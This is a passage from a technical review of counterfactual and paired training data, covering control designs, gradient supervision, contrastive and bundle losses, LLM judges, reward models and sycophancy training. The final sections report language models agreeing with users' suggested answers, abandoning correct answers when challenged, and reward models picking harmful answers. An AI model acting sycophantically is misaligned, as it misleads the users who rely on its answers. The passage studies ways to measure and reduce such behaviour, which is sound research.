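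Howard and colleagues trained on the unchecked edits and still saw improvements. Their main comparison adds a different number of edits from each source, so they repeated it with 8,173 sentences in every training set, including 2,203 edits. The table gives average accuracy over 30 training runs of RoBERTa. The machine edits come from the version of the method that they checked.

| Training data | Sentences | IMDb contrast sets | Twitter | Amazon |
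|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 8,173 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 90.4 |
| Human edits, all | 16,679 | 95.2 | 81.3 | 92.0 |
| Human edits, size held fixed | 8,173 | 92.8 | 80.3 | 91.9 |
| Machine edits, all | 12,905 | 90.9 | 78.8 | 92.2 |
| Machine edits, size held fixed | 8,173 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 91.9 |

The amount of data explains little of the improvement in this experiment, at least for sentiment. Replacing about a quarter of the ordinary sentences with human edits, which kept the training set the same size, raised accuracy by 6.0 points on the contrast sets, 2.4 on Twitter and 1.5 on Amazon, but lowered it by 0.2 on Yelp. Adding the remaining human edits, which doubled the training set, raised accuracy by another 2.4 points on the contrast sets and by almost nothing on Amazon.

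### Why a learning curve is better than one matched size

Edits can help in a small training set and hurt in a larger one, so a comparison at one size may not apply at another. Joshi and He trained models on increasing amounts of SNLI data with edits and on ordinary SNLI sets of the same sizes, then tested them on MNLI. The edits helped only below about 2,000 examples, and beyond that the ordinary data was better. When models were trained on BoolQ and tested on MultiRC, the two kinds of data gave about the same scores at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited data lowered the scores.

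One team could therefore find a positive edit effect with 1,400 SNLI examples and another find none with 8,300, without either making a mistake. This is how Joshi and He reconcile their result at 1,400 examples with that of Huang and colleagues.

They suggest that adding ordinary examples keeps introducing new situations, while adding edits mostly repeats the same kinds of change. In a related experiment, they kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added edit types one at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types. This supports the idea that the variety of edits matters, but it doesn't directly show that variety stops growing in larger sets.

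Hamman and colleagues' explanation is that edits help because they lie close to the boundary between two answers. That would explain why ordinary data catches up in the curves as the set grows, but not why it overtakes the edits. Edits that cover too little of the task, as in the linear model, could explain both.

Howard and colleagues varied only the number of machine edits. As they raised it from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy on the IMDb contrast sets kept improving while accuracy on Amazon levelled off. A team that tested only on the contrast sets would conclude that it should keep generating edits.

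Learning curves also let readers compare costs using their own value of *r*. Suppose a model trained on 500 pairs reaches 70% accuracy, and one trained on ordinary data needs 1,300 examples to do the same. The pairs cost 500 + 500*r*, so they are cheaper if *r* is below 1.6. If, further along the curves, 4,000 pairs do only as well as 6,000 ordinary examples, *r* has to be below 0.5 for the pairs to be cheaper.

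The share of edits in the training set matters too. Joshi and He trained a model on 1,400 examples, half of them edits that only inserted words, and it scored 67.8% on pairs with swapped words, compared with 75.2% for ordinary data. With 7,000 examples, a tenth of them insertions, the figures were 80.4% and 79.9%. The loss disappeared, but the set was larger and also had a smaller share of edits, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

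### The same data with a stronger model

A learning curve also depends on the model. Joshi and He compared BERT with RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 59.7 (0.3) | 73.8 (1.2) |
| SNLI with edits | 60.2 (1.0) | 70.0 (1.1) |

Joshi and He conclude that the edits seem less useful with better pretrained models, which may already learn much of the same information from ordinary data. The loss with RoBERTa is clearer than the gain with BERT. The 95% interval for the edit effect runs from about −0.6 to 1.6 points for BERT and from −5.5 to −2.1 for RoBERTa. These intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues drew five sets of ordinary examples and found no such loss with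 RoBERTa.

Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised accuracy by 14.1 points with ordinary data and 9.8 with edits, far more than any difference between the two kinds of data. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The crossover at about 2,000 examples may occur at a different number for a current model, or not at all.

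## Controls that isolate the pairing itself

Unlike the ordinary-data arm, the paired arm contains edited text and both members of each pair, and either difference could produce an edit effect. On the edited film reviews, BERT beat the ordinary-data arm even when trained on edits without any seeds, so some of the benefit didn't require pairs. A control that measures what pairing adds has to contain edited text without complete pairs.

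### The broken-pair arm

Suppose a team has 1,000 seeds, each with one label-flipping edit. The paired arm uses 500 seeds and their edits. The broken-pair arm uses the same 500 seeds with the edits of the other 500. Both arms have 1,000 texts, half of them edited, and the same people wrote the edits. But a horror review, for example, appears in both a negative and a positive version in the paired arm, and in only one version in the broken-pair arm.

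The two halves of the data may differ by chance, so it is worth training each arm twice:

| Training set | Seeds 1–500 | Seeds 501–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, first run | original and edit | not used |
| Paired, second run | not used | original and edit |
| Broken-pair, first run | original | edit |
| Broken-pair, second run | edit | original |

Each arm uses all 2,000 texts exactly once over its two runs, so an unusually easy or mislabeled text can't favour one arm just by being in its training set.

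A team can build this control from an existing dataset without paying for more edits, but only at a reduced size. With the 1,707 training pairs of film reviews, it could compare 853 complete pairs with 1,706 single texts. The NLI data has four edits per seed, so 1,700 single texts would be compared with only about 340 complete clusters.

### Keeping the number of backgrounds equal

In the example, the broken-pair arm covers 1,000 backgrounds (the parts of a text that the edit leaves unchanged), and the paired arm covers 500. More variety usually helps, so the comparison favors the broken-pair arm. If the paired arm still scores higher, the evidence for pairing is stronger than the margin suggests. A tie is harder to interpret, because pairing might add 3 points to one arm while the extra backgrounds add 3 to the other.

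A second version of the control therefore uses only 500 seeds, taking the originals of 250 and the edits of the other 250. That gives 500 texts, so the team has to show each one twice or add a label-preserving rewrite of each.

| Arm | Texts per pass | Distinct texts | Backgrounds | Unedited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1/2 |
| Broken-pair, extra backgrounds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/2 |
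| Broken-pair, texts repeated | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1/2 |
| Broken-pair, texts rewritten | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1/4 |

Repeating the texts halves the amount of distinct wording, which favours the paired arm. Rewriting them keeps the number of distinct texts but lowers the share of unedited text and introduces a kind of text that the paired arm doesn't have. No control can match the paired arm in every respect, because with 1,000 distinct texts and 500 backgrounds, each background has to appear twice on average, and a control has to replace the flipped partner with some other text.

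Running two versions of the control gives a rough range for the pairing effect. Suppose the paired arm scores 78, the control with extra backgrounds 79 and the control with repeated texts 75. The pairing effect is −1 against the first control and 3 against the second. If extra variety helps, the effect at equal variety probably lies between −1 and 3. A paired arm that beat both controls would be much more convincing evidence that pairing helps.

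### Placebo edits

A placebo edit changes a seed about as much as a real edit does, but without the change under study. The crudest version replaces the same number of words at random positions with random words and keeps the label. A placebo arm built this way has the same number of texts as the paired arm, the same backgrounds and the same number of changed words. If it does equally well, the gain probably came from training on slightly altered copies, which can make it harder for a model to memorise the seeds. If it does worse, that may only be because random words produce broken sentences.

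Label-preserving rewrites solve the fluency problem. They test whether a second fluent version of each seed, with new vocabulary but the same answer, is enough to produce the gain. Qiu and colleagues included such a control, machine-translating each text into another language and back, and kept the number of training examples the same across methods. Their own method, which trains on human edits with an additional loss, beat this control and their other baselines on three of four out-of-distribution tests in both sentiment analysis and NLI. Because both the edits and the loss differ from the control, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

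Neither placebo controls for the editors' habits. To do that, the people who wrote the real edits also have to write placebo edits that change about as many words without changing the answer. In the example of the children and the pizza, an editor could change "pizza" to "sandwich" in the premise, and it would still follow that the children are eating something. If the paired arm beats this placebo on an edited test, the editors' style and the model's familiarity with edited text are unlikely explanations. The editors should avoid altering known shortcuts. Turning a horror review into a romance review, for example, would weaken the genre shortcut, so it would act as a treatment.

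All three placebos keep the seed's label, so they preserve any label imbalance among the seeds, unlike label-flipping edits. Starting with equal numbers of positive and negative seeds avoids this difference.

When the training procedure uses information about which texts belong together, another control is to keep every text and label but assign the wrong partners. This tests whether the procedure helps merely by restraining the model, regardless of which texts are paired. The wrong partners should have opposite labels, as the true ones do. Otherwise the control also gives the model false information about the labels. Wrong matching has no effect with an ordinary loss, which doesn't use the pairing.

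### Replacing the edited words with noise

The case for pairs assumes that editors change the words that matter. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues, in their study of why edited data works, replaced words in the 1,700 original film reviews with random ones, then trained on those reviews without any edited copies. In one condition they replaced the words that editors had changed, and in the other they replaced all the other words. The table gives average accuracy over five repetitions.

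| Model | Words replaced | Original IMDb | Edited IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | None | 87.8 | 51.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| SVM | Edited words | 76.7 | 17.1 | 46.5 | 51.5 |
| SVM | All other words | 78.0 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 81.4 |
| BERT | None | 87.4 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| BERT | Edited words | 69.0 | 31.8 | 56.1 | 52.3 |
| BERT | All other words | 71.3 | 81.0 | 61.8 | 70.1 |

Both kinds of damage lowered the SVM's accuracy on original IMDb reviews by similar amounts, 11.1 and 9.8 points. On Yelp, losing the edited words lowered accuracy by 28.4 points (the paper's text gives 28.7), to about the level of guessing, while losing all the other words raised it by 1.5 points. The unedited words were useful on IMDb but slightly harmful on Yelp, as one would expect of shortcuts.

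The 17.1% accuracy on edited reviews is well below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. Without the words that express the opinion, the SVM relied on the background, which each edited review shares with a seed that has the opposite label. It therefore gave most edited reviews the label of their seed.

BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Replacing all the unedited words lowered its Yelp accuracy by 13.6 points instead of raising it, although replacing 10% to 30% of them raised it by 1 to 2 points. BERT depends on context more than a classifier based on word frequencies does, so reviews made up mostly of random words may have damaged its training in other ways.

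As a control for the editors' choices, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test with words chosen by a program. When the program replaced the words with the highest attention weights in a neural network, the SVM's Yelp accuracy fell by only 4.0 points. With words chosen by a gradient-based method, it fell by 7.7. The editors seem to have found something that these methods did not identify, although the three sets of words may have differed in length.

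The number of words replaced matters in the NLI version of the test. Kaushik and colleagues used words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label, and kept only examples with at least ten highlighted words. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 75.6% to 53.3% when random words replaced the highlighted ones, and to 70.8% when random words replaced the rest. But many of these examples had more highlighted words than other words, so replacing the highlighted words also changed more of the text.

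An edited copy can help only if editors change words whose meaning carries over to new sources, and the experiment supports the view that they do. Because none of these models trained on pairs, the experiment cannot show whether the copy must also be paired with its seed to help.

### Automatic style transfer as a control

Kaushik and colleagues also asked whether careful human edits were necessary. They used four style-transfer systems, published between 2017 and 2020, to rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. They then trained four kinds of classifier on three separate datasets: the seeds plus the machine-rewritten reviews, the seeds plus the human edits, and 3,400 ordinary reviews.

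Training on the human edits beat training on ordinary data in all 12 comparisons on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. Training on the automatic rewrites did so in only 8 of 48 comparisons, six of them on Twitter, although the paper describes the rewrites as often better. Adding a second copy of each example with the opposite label was therefore not enough by itself to consistently beat ordinary data.

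This comparison is limited as a control for pairing because the automatic rewrites are also paired with their seeds. It varies the quality of the edits and keeps the pairing. The automatic rewrites were probably of low quality. The systems worked best on single sentences of up to 30 tokens, so the researchers truncated longer sentences, rewrote each one separately and joined the results. Some of the rewritten reviews presumably lost content or still expressed the original opinion. Current language models can rewrite a whole review coherently, so the gap between human and automatic edits may now be much smaller.

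*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* suggests, though, that an automatic edit can help even if it isn't written to fit its context. The method replaces the sentence that best predicts a review's label with a sentence from a review with the opposite label, and keeps the training set at its original size. In beer reviews labeled by smell, the model selected a sentence that people had marked as discussing smell 56.0% of the time before augmentation, 77.8% after one round and 93.6% after the last. These figures measure which sentence the model uses, not its accuracy on new data, and the experiment had no unpaired arm.

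### Gradient supervision

Researchers who want a model to use the pairing have to build it into the loss. Teney and colleagues did this with a method called gradient supervision. The gradient, *g*, is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's output fastest. If *d* is the difference between the two members of a pair, as vectors, the extra loss is:

1 − (*g* · *d*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*d*‖)

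The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The loss is 0 if they are the same, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. With two labels, *d* has to run from the negative member to the positive one for the sign to be right. The full training loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times this term, where λ sets the weight given to the pairs.

Suppose a review has two features, opinion and genre, with romance counted as +1 and horror as −1. A negative horror review is (−1, −1) and its edited copy is (1, −1), so their difference *d* is (2, 0). A linear classifier that weights the features equally has a gradient in the direction (1, 1), which gives a loss of 0.29. A classifier that uses only the opinion has a loss of 0. If the original were instead paired with a positive romance review, (1, 1), *d* would be (2, 2), and the classifier with equal weights would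 have a loss of 0.

The method assumes that the two members of each pair are close together, because a gradient describes only small changes. It also adds two backward passes for every batch, so it uses more computation than ordinary training even when the amount of data and number of updates are equal.

### What happened with random partners

Teney and colleagues compared gradient supervision with ordinary training on the same seeds and edits, and also trained models on seeds paired with random partners. Besides film reviews and NLI, they used COCO, a set of photographs in which the task is to list the objects present. A program made the edited copies by removing an object, such as the person on a surfboard. The COCO scores are mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the film review and NLI scores are accuracy.

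| Test | Seeds only | Seeds and edits | With extra loss, true pairs | With extra loss, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| COCO, edited | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| IMDb, original | 82.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 49.2 |
| IMDb, edited | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 52.0 |
| Yelp | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| SNLI, edited | 59.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| MNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

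The result is clearest for the photographs. The extra loss added 1.2 points on edited images when the pairs were true but nothing when they were random, so the gain depended on correct matching. It was much smaller than the 5.9 points gained from adding the edited images, though that figure includes any effect of having more data.

On film reviews, true pairs added 2.5 points on the edited test and 1.4 on Yelp. Random pairs reduced accuracy on the edited test from 88.7% to 52.0%, about chance. Most of the 39-point gap between true and random pairs is therefore harm done by the random pairs, and the gap should not be treated as the value of pairing. Teney and colleagues report a best λ of 20 for the reviews, so if the random arm used the same value, the false information from random pairs outweighed the ordinary loss.

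The collapse is still surprising. The review classifier is linear, so its gradient has the same direction for every input, and the extra loss mostly pulls that direction towards the average difference between positive and negative members. However the members are matched, that average equals the mean of the positives minus the mean of the negatives. The loss scales each difference to the same length, so matching would have some effect, but random partners with opposite labels should still have done far better than guessing. Perhaps many of the random partners had the same label, in which case the control changed more than the pairing.

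On MNLI, the random pairs did nearly as well as the true ones. Ordinary training on seeds and edits scored 42.4%. Adding the extra loss raised this by 4.4 points with true pairs and by 3.3 points with random pairs, so about three quarters of the gain came from the extra loss itself and the other 1.1 points came from correct matching. λ was only 0.01 in this experiment. On the edited SNLI test, correct matching accounted for more of the gain, 2.6 of the 3.4 points.

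These were small text models that averaged word vectors. Each text score comes from an ensemble of six copies, with no measure of how much the score would vary if the researchers retrained the whole ensemble. A difference of 1.1 points could easily be chance.

The point about averages also applies to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to declining to answer. The paper subtracts the average activations for one set of prompts from those for another. If the two sets come from different sources, the result can also reflect differences between the sources. The paper therefore builds pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the phrase that gives the model a reason to decline. This removes the difference between sources because both sets contain the same templates. Shuffling the prompts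 within each set would leave the result unchanged because the averages would stay the same.

### Contrastive and bundle losses

Qiu and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which makes a model's internal representations more similar for texts with the same label and less similar for texts with different labels. For a text and one other text *p* with the same label, the loss is:

−log [ exp(*s*ₚ/τ) / (exp(*s*ₚ/τ) + Σ exp(*s*ₙ/τ)) ]

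Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the representations of two texts, and the sum covers every text in the batch with a different label. τ controls how sharply the loss concentrates on the most similar of these texts. The researchers put seeds and their edited copies in the same batch, so the sum for each text includes its partner, and they combine this loss with ordinary cross-entropy.

A gain from this method may not come from the pairing. Its developers say that comparing a text with its partner directs the model towards the edited words, while comparing it with the other texts in the batch makes the model use the context as well. They added the loss mainly for the second purpose, which relies on texts that are not partners. A direct test would use the same data and loss but never put partners in the same batch.

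Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, group closely related questions with their answers. In one bundle, the first question asks whether *Marsilea* or *Brabejum* is the plant genus with more species, and the second changes "more" to "less". The most successful of their losses compares how probable an answer is under each question:

−log [ *P*(answer | right question) / (*P*(answer | right question) + *P*(answer | other question)) ]

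Suppose the model gives "Marsilea" a probability of 0.6 for the first question and 0.5 for the second. The new loss is then 0.61. If the second probability falls to 0.1, the new loss falls to 0.15, while the ordinary loss on the first question stays the same. The new loss performs badly alone, so the researchers always combine it with the ordinary one.

Researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a language model, on comparison questions from the HotpotQA dataset and used a program to write the opposite questions. They grouped each question with its opposite in a bundle. Adding the opposite questions with an ordinary loss raised the share of bundles in which every answer was right from 51.2% to 76.7%, and using a bundle loss raised it to 87.3%. Exact-match accuracy on the test set rose from 70.8% to 73.9% with the added questions and to 77.1% with the bundle loss, so about half of that improvement came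 from the additional questions and half from the new loss.

Their experiment on ROPES, another reading dataset, added no examples because the training set already contains pairs of nearly identical questions. The bundle loss raised development accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and test accuracy from 56.7% to 60.5%. Longer training with the ordinary loss did not help. The gain therefore did not come from more data, new writers or more updates, but the loss might also work with badly matched bundles.

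Dua and colleagues also made bundles from a single question, its right answer and plausible wrong answers sampled from the model. They report 77.6% on the ROPES development set with these bundles, slightly more than with pairs of questions. The table with this figure repeats another score from the question-pair experiment, so the table may not describe only the sampled bundles. If it does, the result suggests that contrasting a right answer with plausible wrong ones is enough, without a second question.

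### Direct tests are still rare

*Enhancing Interpretability and Effectiveness in Recommendation with Numerical Features* (2025) trains one version of a recommendation model with only the loss on additional examples and others with only a loss that compares pairs. None of the versions the paper lists uses mismatched pairs.

*RePair* (2026), which trains models to match images with captions, finds matches that a model wrongly accepts and edits them into correct ones. With the number of synthetic examples held fixed, starting from ordinary examples instead of the model's errors lowered the share of searches whose first result was correct by 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Training on the wrong matches without their corrected partners was only slightly better than standard training. But this comparison doesn't isolate the pairing, because removing the partners also removes their content. A broken-pair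 arm would keep the same number of corrected examples but take them from other pairs.

The evidence on pairing is much thinner than the evidence on edited data in general. Teney and colleagues tested random partners, but only with a loss that uses the pairs. The closest comparison with an ordinary loss is Khashabi and colleagues' test of cluster sizes. It found no difference, but its single-question sets may have contained both seeds and edits. None of these studies compares complete pairs with a broken-pair arm of the same size and mix.

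## Paired data in training judges, reward models and assistants

A large language model can already do most of the tasks that researchers fine-tune it for, unlike BERT, which cannot classify film reviews until someone fine-tunes it. Experiments on large language models therefore need one more baseline, the model before fine-tuning. A few thousand training examples of any kind can also change how long the model's answers are, whether it reasons before answering and how often it refuses.

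Which model writes the training answers can matter more than the edits. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore users' suggestions when answering questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when the training answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, but only to 89.1% when Gemini wrote them itself. A team that used Gemini's answers in its paired arm and GPT-3.5's in its control could therefore find an apparent edit effect of more than 20 points even if the edits did nothing.

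For a language model, the ordinary training data used as a comparison has to match the counterfactual pairs in number of examples, prompt format, answer style and answer source.

### Judges

A judge is a language model that checks the output of other models. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained judges that read one response and decide whether it meets a criterion. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, separately for each of six yes/no criteria, such as whether a response is correct, invents facts or contains criminal content. They argue that labeled responses to different queries differ in too many ways to show which difference decides the label.

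Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation (CPA) starts from a labeled response. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second response to the same query that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two responses twice, once in each order, and the pair is kept only if both verdicts match the intended labels. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another, up to a fixed number of times. The second response is used only in pairs, and each kept pair becomes two training examples, one for each order, where the task is to pick the response that meets the criterion.

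Each training example includes a rationale before the verdict. For the single-response examples, Qwen3-8B wrote two rationales reaching the correct verdict for each response, and DeepSeek-R1 supplied one only where Qwen3-8B could not. This keeps much of the training text in the model's own style.

The audit checks the labels but not how small the edit is. In the worked example from Zangooei and colleagues, the original response gives tips on pickpocketing, while the edited one refuses and offers advice on personal safety. The two responses differ in tone, length and nearly every word, although the paper describes them as differing only in whether they meet the criterion.

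The table gives the results of testing each judge on single responses. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels.

| Training | Examples, all six criteria | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.5 |
| Single responses | 6,872 | 87.9 |
| Pairs | 6,284 | 75.9 |
| Separate judges for each, merged | 13,156 | 86.6 |
| Single responses and pairs together (CPA) | 13,156 | 90.4 |

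Adding the pairs raised the average by 2.5 points. The smallest gain was 1.0 point, on leaking unsafe content, and the largest was 4.7, on invented facts. But adding the pairs also nearly doubled the training set and, with four passes in batches of 16, the number of updates. The experiment did not include a judge trained on about 13,000 single-response examples, so it does not show whether the gain came from the edits or from the extra data.

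The sets of single responses and pairs are similar in size, but comparing them doesn't measure the effect of an edit either. The judge trained only on pairs was never trained to judge a single response, which the test requires. It scored only 1.4 points above the untrained model.

Another useful arm would add the edited responses as single-response examples, to show whether the comparison format helps. A broken-pair arm would also be informative, because CPA puts both responses into one prompt, so even an ordinary loss depends on which responses are paired. TruthfulQA, the source of the correctness examples, already has a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. Training on those loosely matched pairs would show whether writing closely matched pairs is worth the extra work.

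Zangooei and colleagues were mainly interested in whether to train one judge on both formats or to train two and average their weights. They approximate each training loss by a quadratic curve. Suppose the single-response loss has its minimum at θ₁ and curvature *h*₁, and the pair loss has its minimum at θ₂ and curvature *h*₂. If a share *w* of the examples are single responses, joint training along one direction in the space of weights ends at:

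(*w* *h*₁ θ₁ + (1 − *w*) *h*₂ θ₂) / (*w* *h*₁ + (1 − *w*) *h*₂)

With equal numbers of both formats, *h*₁ = 4 and *h*₂ = 1, joint training moves one fifth of the way from θ₁ to θ₂. Averaging the two models equally moves halfway, even though the pairs provide little information about that direction. As this predicts, joint training beat merging on all six criteria at each of the three merging weights tested. This result compares ways of combining the two kinds of data, so it doesn't show whether pairs are better than ordinary examples.

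Overlap between the training and test sets may also have affected the correctness result. The researchers divided TruthfulQA by answer, so a question's incorrect answer could be in the training set and its correct answer in the test set. DeepSeek-V3.2 might then write an edited response much like the test answer. The overlap may matter little because the judge's prompt includes a reference answer anyway, but correctness had one of the larger gains, 3.2 points.

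The CPA judges also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had no task-specific training, by 11.8 points on average. Training on single responses alone accounts for 9.3 of those points. The reported variation comes from ten rounds of testing. Each judge was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### Reward models

Developers use a reward model's scores to train another model or to choose among its answers. The reward model usually learns from preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. If the scores are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the usual model for the probability that people prefer the first answer is:

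*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)))

Training minimises −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the preferred answer beats the other one. Every example is therefore a pair, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. An ordinary-data arm needs as many ordinary preference pairs, in which the two answers differ in many respects, as there are counterfactual pairs in the other arm.

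This loss also changes how edits affect a shortcut. If a score is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, a feature with the same value in both answers cancels out of the difference between their scores, so the pair provides no direct information about that feature's weight.

| Kind of pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in length | Direct effect on the weight of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more accurate and longer | 1 | 1 | Raises it |
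| Accuracy edited, length unchanged | 1 | 0 | None |
| Rejected answer rewritten to be longer | 1 | −1 | Lowers it |
| Tie between a longer and a shorter answer | 0 | 1 | Moves it towards zero |

Editing a film review to flip its label cancels any shortcut the edit leaves unchanged, because the same feature then appears with both labels. In a preference pair, the same kind of edit only avoids strengthening a shortcut such as length. It can still help indirectly, because when the model gives more weight to accuracy, less of the preference data is left for length to explain.

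*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, a method that combines edits that change an answer's quality with pairs of irrelevant answers labelled as ties. Crome starts with about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies five attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, and writes versions of the answers that are better or worse in one of them. A filter then keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or uncertain. The final training set is about 3.5 times the original size.

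The main comparison is with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions and has a training set similar in size to Crome's. The next table shows how often reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT chose the better of two answers when reading both together. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench changes the wording or format of RewardBench examples in ways that should not change which answer is better.

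| Training data | Relative size | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 1 | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary pairs and RRM's additions | about 3.5 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary pairs and Crome's additions | about 3.5 | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome's raw gain on RewardBench is 6.6 points. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it, since the standard deviation over three runs was below 0.6 points for each method. Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs fell slightly, which fits the earlier pattern that edits help least on data from the training source.

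RRM is a rough control for data volume, and Crome beat it by 5.3 points on RewardBench. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because RRM's additions are not ordinary preference pairs. Recognising that an answer belongs to another question is probably easier than judging two serious attempts, so RRM may be a weak control. A better control would use about 210,000 ordinary pairs, with the additional ones passing the same difficulty filter. If that many weren't available, the researchers could shrink Crome's set to 60,000. Without either control, the results don't show that adding edited answers helps more than adding human or model preferences.

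The source of the new text also differs. RRM reuses existing answers, while Crome adds answers and judgments from Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT generated these instead, Crome's advantage over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The paper interprets the remaining advantage as evidence that the method does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge. But Gemma-3-27B-IT is still three times the size of the model it helped train, and at least half of the advantage depended on which model wrote the edits.

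The researchers also trained a version of Crome without ties, and all four versions with ties did better, as the weighted-sum example suggests. None of these versions measures the effect of pairing. That would require comparing each edited answer with a different answer to the same question, instead of with the answer it came from.

Crome beat the ordinary reward model by 9.7 points on the safety part of RewardBench, but its advantage was smaller when the reward models had to choose between answers to harmful requests. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B-IT write 32 answers to each request and used each reward model to pick the best. The chosen answer was harmful 42.1% of the time with the ordinary reward model, 41.7% with RRM and 39.4% with Crome.

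Two other projects edit the shortcut instead. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrites rejected answers to add one of five faults, including jargon and vagueness, and leaves the preferred answers unchanged. The researchers mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences, and fine-tuned existing reward models on the mixture. The models' skew towards all five faults fell. Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning gives a raw gain. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs would show how much of the correction came from additional human preferences.

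*RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies a reward model's biases, then uses GPT-4o to add them to rejected answers with as few changes as possible. A judge keeps a pair only if the preferred answer is still better in substance and only the rewritten answer shows the bias. This filtering left 811, 775 and 528 pairs for three reward models.

In both designs the rewritten answer is always the rejected one, so a reward model could learn to penalize the rewriter's style instead of the fault. A placebo arm, in which the same language model rewrites the rejected answers without adding the fault, would separate these two explanations. Crome reduces this risk because its edited answers are sometimes the preferred ones.

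### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view. Each training pair for reducing it consists of a question and a copy with a cue added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. The correct answer stays the same, so adding the cue is a label-preserving edit.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, using pairs of prompts with and without a cue suggesting an answer. They trained the model to give the same answer with the cue as it had given without it. This requires no correct labels, but it also teaches the model to repeat any mistakes it made without the cue. The suggested answer was random and sometimes right, so the model couldn't do well by always rejecting it.

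The control matches format and answer source unusually closely. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own answers to questions without the cue, using the same total number of tokens and the same mix of answers with and without written reasoning as in the other arm. Both arms also included the same 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions. They repeated the fine-tuning eight times for each arm and averaged the results.

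All but two of the tests measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. Of the other two, one measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user asked "Are you sure?", and the other measured how often reversing the order of two texts changed which one the model chose. Lower percentages are better.

| Cue in the test | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
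|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square beside an answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two texts | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The raw improvement on the trained cue is 20 points, of which 7 come from fine-tuning on ordinary answers and 13 are the edit effect. On the cues left out of training, the raw improvement averages 16 points, with 5 from ordinary fine-tuning and 11 from the edits. Comparing only the models before and after training would therefore have overstated the edit effect by about half. For the black squares, more than half of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning.

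The edit effect did not require complete pairs in the training data. The researchers needed each question with and without its cue to produce the training answers, but the model in the consistency arm trained only on the version with the cue. The pairing effect is therefore unknown. A further experiment could measure it by comparing an arm that adds the same questions without cues to an arm that adds different questions without cues.

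Varying the edit helped here, as it did in the linear model. The main training set used 64 paraphrases of the cue, added a negated version and varied the cue's position. The average reduction on the untrained cues was 37% with this varied set, 20% with a single version and 12% for the control. However, when the question itself was paraphrased, both arms gave slightly less consistent answers than the original model.

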